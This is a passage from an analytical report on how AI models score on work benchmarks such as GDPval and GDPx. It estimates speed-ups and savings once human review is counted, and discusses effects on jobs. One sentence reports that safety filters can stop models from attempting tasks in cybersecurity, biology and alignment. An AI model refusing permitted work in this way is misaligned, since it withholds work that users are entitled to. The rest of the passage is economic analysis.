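The first two rows describe the same work. Hong and colleagues report that GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the requirements on average, but that Epoch would have rejected or revised its work on every task if an employee had submitted it. The acceptance rate was zero partly because the researchers had dropped basic chart-making from the tasks once Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably. A November follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), found that none of six models, including the two in the title, met the standard for employees.

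SemiAnalysis' *GDPx* is harder still. It has 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, biology, law and quantitative trading, and was built with 14 specialist data companies. Claude Opus 5.5 had the best score, 12%, when the benchmark launched in early November. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 19.3% and Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 16.4% by November 26.

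These scores are low partly by design. GDPval aimed for typical work, while GDPx aimed for tasks that would leave the best models plenty of room to improve. At launch, nearly every model scored exactly zero in law and finance. Safety filters also lower some scores, because they can stop a model from attempting tasks in cybersecurity, biology and alignment. A score of 19% therefore does not mean that AI can do a fifth of the work in these fields, and it does not show how a human specialist would score.

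Commercial interests may influence which tests companies build and publicize. Scale AI and the hiring and data company Mercor sell training data and evaluations to AI developers, and GDPx's partners are in a similar business. They benefit when a test shows that leading models still have much room to improve. OpenAI and Anthropic sell the models and benefit from high scores. These interests are a reason to look closely at how each group chose its tasks, though they don't make the results wrong.

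Mercor has also tested people against a fixed standard. *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026) describes a trial in which 12 licensed accountants with an average of five and a half years' experience worked through four month-end scenarios. They had to find the right numbers in a company's files, do the calculations and produce a table. The accountants scored 37% on average. Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 of its attempts and finished each in under ten minutes, while most of the accountants' attempts took between 30 minutes and three hours.

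A model could fail to meet most of the standard on a test like this and still beat the average accountant. GPT-5 scored about 69% on the same tasks, well above the human average, although it had lost most of its comparisons on GDPval. GDPval's experts were far more experienced than these accountants. The work also differed, because Mercor's tasks gave credit for finding and combining exact numbers, while GDPval's graders judged the whole deliverable.

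The accountants' low scores are also partly due to how Mercor built the tasks. The task writers had designed them to make AI models fail, with hidden requirements that built on one another, so one missed number could ruin a result. They expected a junior accountant to score only 30% and a mid-level one 55%. Mercor then simplified the tasks for the trial, which helps explain Opus 5's perfect score. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* gives the same model 54.5% on the full accounting test.

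The accountants had no colleagues to ask and no prior knowledge of the company. Barton notes that this made the tasks harder for them, and that the trial did not measure skills such as talking to clients and asking the right questions.

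## What the scores say about time, money and the economy

OpenAI announced in September 2025 that leading models could complete the GDPval tasks about 100 times faster and 100 times cheaper than experts. In a caveat quoted by Dataconomy, the company said these figures count only the model's running time and the price of using it through OpenAI's API. They leave out the time people spend supervising the model, asking for changes and fitting its work into their own.

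Patwardhan and colleagues give the ratios for each OpenAI model, along with a more realistic estimate in which a professional reviews the work and redoes it if necessary:

| Model | Win rate | Speed, model alone | Speed with review | Cost, model alone | Cost with review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327x | 0.87x | 5,172x | 0.90x |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186x | 1.02x | 1,265x | 1.06x |
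| o3 | 35.2% | 161x | 1.08x | 480x | 1.13x |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90x | 1.12x | 474x | 1.18x |

GPT-4o, the weakest model, has the best speed and cost ratios when it works alone, because those ratios don't account for quality. Once review is included, using GPT-4o makes the work slower and more expensive. OpenAI's *A scorecard for the AI age* (2026) later similarly advised finance chiefs that a low-priced model may need more attempts, more time or more human review to get a good result.

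### Trying the model first

In the more realistic estimate, a professional gives the task to the model, reviews the result, and either uses it or does the whole task from scratch. The average time is

T = M + R + (1 − w)H

where M is the model's running time, R is the review time, w is the model's win rate and H is the time an expert needs without AI. On the public tasks, H averaged 404 minutes and R averaged 109. GPT-5's speed ratio of 90 implies that M was about 4.5 minutes. With a win rate of 39%,

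T = 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes

An expert working alone takes 404 minutes per task. Trying GPT-5 first cuts this by 44 minutes to 360, which makes the work 1.12 times faster. The expert's time costs $361, the review $86 and the model less than a dollar, so trying GPT-5 first saves about $54 per task.

Using the model saves time only if the expert time it saves, which is its win rate multiplied by the time an expert takes, exceeds the time needed to run it and review its output. Running and reviewing take 113.5 minutes and an expert takes 404, so the break-even win rate is about 28%. GPT-4o's win rate was far below this, and o4-mini's was barely above it.

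Review time also limits the speed-up to about 3.6 times (404/113.5), because the professional would still spend 113.5 minutes reviewing each task even if the model won every time. A faster model would hardly help, since running time is already a small part of the total.

OpenAI has not published the same calculation for its later models. As an illustration, GPT-5.5's score of 84.9% would give a speed-up of about 2.3 times if ties count as successes and running and review times have stayed the same. Counting only clear wins, estimated earlier at 64%, would reduce this to about 1.6 times.

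These estimates assume that the professional tries the model on every task, but someone who knows which tasks suit the model can do better than the average speed-up. Gizmodo's *OpenAI says ChatGPT can already do some work tasks* (2025) lists Claude Opus 4.1's win-or-tie rates by occupation, which run from 81% for counter and rental clerks to 2% for audio and video technicians. With the average times above, trying the model first would make the clerks' work about twice as fast and the technicians' work about a fifth slower. Five tasks per occupation are too few for precise rates, but a gap of 79 points is too large to be chance.

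### Retries, repairs and costly mistakes

Patwardhan and colleagues also consider a professional who keeps asking the model for new versions. Allowing unlimited attempts raises GPT-5's speed-up to 1.39 times. The same formula gives 1.21 times for two attempts.

These figures assume that every attempt has the same 39% chance of success, however many have already failed. The researchers think this underestimates the model, because a professional would improve the request after each failure and review later versions more quickly. But a failure also suggests that the task is difficult for the model, which would make later attempts less likely to succeed.

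Data in *Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2026) suggest that this second effect is large. The researchers ran GLM 5.2, a model with public weights, on the 220 public tasks several times. An AI judge rated its work as good as or better than an expert's about 58% of the time. The first two attempts had the same outcome on 78% of the tasks, compared with about 51% if the attempts had been independent. This implies that after a failed first attempt, the second succeeded only about 27% of the time. If GPT-5's chances fell in the same proportion, from 39% to 18%, a simple second attempt would succeed less often than the break-even rate and so waste time.

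A different assumption makes the estimate too pessimistic. The formula treats every deliverable that loses to the expert's as useless, but other experts rated only about 18% of all GPT-5's deliverables as unfit for use. If the professional redid only those, the speed-up would be about 2.2 times, though some of the work kept would be weaker than an expert's. Repairing a flawed draft may also be quicker than starting again.

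The review time of 109 minutes could be too high or too low. It comes from the first time each grader worked on a question, so it includes reading a request and files that the person assigning the task would already know. But graders also had an expert's version to compare with, which a reviewer at work usually doesn't. The formula leaves out the time needed to write such a detailed request, as well as any review of human work, which many employers require. If a supervisor also spent 109 minutes reviewing every human deliverable, GPT-5's speed-up would rise to 1.20 times.

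The estimated savings also exclude the cost of serious errors, as Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge. About 2% of GPT-5's deliverables were dangerously wrong. If reviewers missed one in ten of these, an average loss of $27,000 per missed error would cancel the $54 saved per task. A loss that large is unlikely in a concierge's work but quite possible in a lawyer's or a nurse's. Human experts also make serious errors, but GDPval did not measure how often.

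### How long the tasks take

The result depends heavily on H, the expert's time, and the published figures for H vary a lot. Patwardhan and colleagues use an average of 404 minutes (6.7 hours) in their cost analysis but report an average of 9.5 hours elsewhere for the same 220 tasks, and they do not explain the difference.

The average task time is 2.8 hours longer in the statistics than in the cost analysis. The cost analysis may have left out a few very long tasks, the longest of which is 100 hours, and this could explain some of the gap. But the average value of a task, calculated from hours and wages, is $398 in the statistics and $361 in the cost analysis. The extra 2.8 hours are worth only $37, or less than $14 an hour, while even concierges and recreation workers earn about $17 an hour in Zeinali and colleagues' data. Leaving out long tasks could not by itself produce such a low hourly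 value, so the two average times probably come from different sets of time estimates.

Zeinali and colleagues report a much lower median time for the same tasks, 2.34 hours compared with OpenAI's five. The data company Snorkel AI supplied the new times, which cover reading the request, using the files, doing the work and checking it. OpenAI's task writers estimated how long the work takes in real life, which may include finding information and working out what the client wants. That could explain part of the gap. The new times may not be exact measurements either, because the paper calls them "recorded" in one place and estimates in another.

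These differences are large enough to change the conclusion about GPT-5, if running and review times stay fixed:

| Expert time per task | Source | Break-even win rate | Speed-up with GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.34 hours | Median, Zeinali and colleagues | 81% | 0.71x |
| 5 hours | Median, Patwardhan and colleagues | 38% | 1.01x |
| 6.7 hours | Average, cost analysis | 28% | 1.12x |
| 9.5 hours | Average, task statistics | 20% | 1.24x |

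The first row is too pessimistic, because few people would spend almost two hours reviewing work that takes a little over two hours to do. But it shows why the ratio of review time to working time matters more than the model's speed, since checking a short task can take nearly as long as doing it.

### Turning win rates into dollars

Zeinali and colleagues use GDPval to estimate the economic value an AI system produces per unit of energy. They value a deliverable that wins or ties at the expert's time multiplied by the median wage in that occupation, and one that loses at zero. They then subtract the cost of running the model and divide by the energy used. Unlike OpenAI, they weight occupations by each sector's share of GDP and the number of people employed.

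GLM 5.2, the most capable model, produced work worth $74.19 per task at a cost of $1.92, for a net value of $72.27. It saved 1.64 hours of expert time and used about as much energy as a laptop does in four hours of work. Gemma 4 31B, a smaller model, produced 56% of the net value with 23% of the energy. That is about 2.5 times as much value per joule, which makes it the better choice for a fixed energy budget.

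The dollar figures leave out human review. OpenAI's average review took 109 minutes and cost $86, which is more than GLM 5.2 saved in either time or money. Shorter tasks should need less review, so GLM 5.2 might still save money, but much less than $72. The AI judge adds uncertainty because it agreed with human experts on only 23 of 32 comparisons.

The researchers also compared GLM 5.2 with experts who had used Claude, which is the more relevant comparison for an employer whose staff already use AI. It matched these experts only about half as often as it matched experts working alone, and each success replaced less working time. Its net value per joule was 70% lower, and its time saving per joule was 65% lower.

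The same data provide a rough estimate of how much time AI saves the experts. Those who used Claude took about 23% less time, but the 95% interval runs from 5% more time to 46% less. Different people worked with and without AI, which makes the comparison harder to interpret.

Zeinali and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure GDP. Multiplying expert time by wages gives roughly what the work would have cost to produce, but a client may value it at much more or much less. Under this method, a report that nobody reads has the same value as one that prevents a bad investment, if both took the same time at the same wage.

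### From tasks to jobs

OpenAI's chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, sees the results as good news for workers. In an interview republished by BusinessGhana, he said people in these occupations can use models to offload some of their work and do "potentially higher value things". OpenAI also said that most jobs involve more than tasks that can be written down. Transformer discussed the more worrying question of when AI will take people's jobs, and described GDPval as the first serious test of AI on everyday work across the economy, not only on coding.

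Patwardhan and colleagues warn that others could misuse the results to make premature claims about job replacement. They also say the results should not guide decisions about hiring, firing, promotion or pay. This is sensible, because a win rate does not determine what an employer will do with the time saved. Chatterji's prediction holds only if there is higher-value work to do and workers can do it. An employer that needs a fixed number of reports might cut staff instead, while one whose clients would buy more reports at a lower price might hire.

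The rest of the job also limits the gain. If AI makes a share s of someone's work k times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole job becomes

1 / (1 − s + s/k)

times faster. Suppose half of a job consists of tasks like GDPval's. Doing them 2.3 times faster makes the whole job 1.4 times faster, and even doing them 100 times faster would not quite double the speed. Meetings, phone calls and waiting for decisions become the bottleneck. Brand and Burnham's doubts about whole professions, described in the previous section, apply here too, because GDPval leaves out much of this other work.

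Sources also disagree about why capable models have not already had a larger effect. OpenAI's *Ending the capability overhang* uses GDPval as a measure of what AI tools can do and argues that most people use little of that ability. According to heise online's *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications*, OpenAI concedes that better models alone do not raise productivity and argues that companies and countries must build AI more deeply into their work. The article objects that AI may not be ready for use everywhere and that OpenAI would profit from wider use.

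The break-even calculation supports part of heise online's objection. A company was probably right not to use GPT-5 for tasks on which the model won less than 28% of the time. As win rates rise, such decisions become a weaker explanation for unused AI ability on tasks like GDPval's, and slow adoption becomes a more plausible one.

Kan and colleagues of SemiAnalysis call it a mistake to build a general test around shares of GDP or O*NET occupations, because they expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few fields where the best models bring a high return. Their own benchmark deliberately leaves out government, real estate and insurance.

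Zeinali and colleagues' results partly support this view. GLM 5.2's net value per task ranged from $23 in sales occupations to $205 in architecture and engineering. But Kan and colleagues, who were launching a rival to GDPval, mainly want to track the best models and where AI companies will earn money. A test of how AI might affect ordinary office workers still needs to include the work they do.

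### Use and output

Evidence from workplaces is more direct, although much of it comes from OpenAI and measures how much AI is used. *OpenAI enterprise usage surges 8x amid Google “code red”* (Çelebi, 2025) reports that workers said AI saved them 40 to 60 minutes a day. Over an eight-hour day, that would make work 1.09 to 1.14 times faster. This range includes the 1.12 calculated for GPT-5, but the match may be a coincidence, because the workers estimated their own savings and used AI for many tasks outside GDPval.

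*The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026), an OpenAI study by Elliott Mokski and Suproteem Sarkar, tests whether GDPval gains are related to how businesses use AI. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026) reports that from April to November 2026, weekly requests to OpenAI's strongest models rose 3.5 times per active business user, while requests to all its models rose 1.4 times. Much of the increase for the strongest models therefore came from people switching to them from weaker ones.

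Across 19 types of department, the strongest models' share of use tended to grow faster where GPT-5.6 had improved more on GDPval. The correlation was 0.34, so GDPval gains account for about 12% of the variation in that growth. With only 19 data points, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from about −0.14 to 0.69, so the data are compatible with no relationship. Mokski and Sarkar conclude that benchmarks may help to forecast use but miss other factors that influence it.

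More use does not necessarily mean more finished work. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) studied Codex, OpenAI's tool for delegating longer tasks to AI. The number of active users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. In June, the median OpenAI employee in a legal role generated 13 times as much AI output as in November 2025. The researchers measured this output in tokens, the small pieces of text that models produce, so the increase does not mean that the legal department completed 13 times as many contracts.

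Speeding up one step of a project may do little to speed up the whole. Suppose coding makes up a third of the work behind a software release, and AI makes the coding three times faster. By the bottleneck formula above, the work as a whole would go only about 1.3 times faster, because testing, review and decisions about what to build would take as long as before. GDPval's deliverables, such as spreadsheets and legal memos, are more like the code than the release, because someone still has to check them and decide what to do with them.
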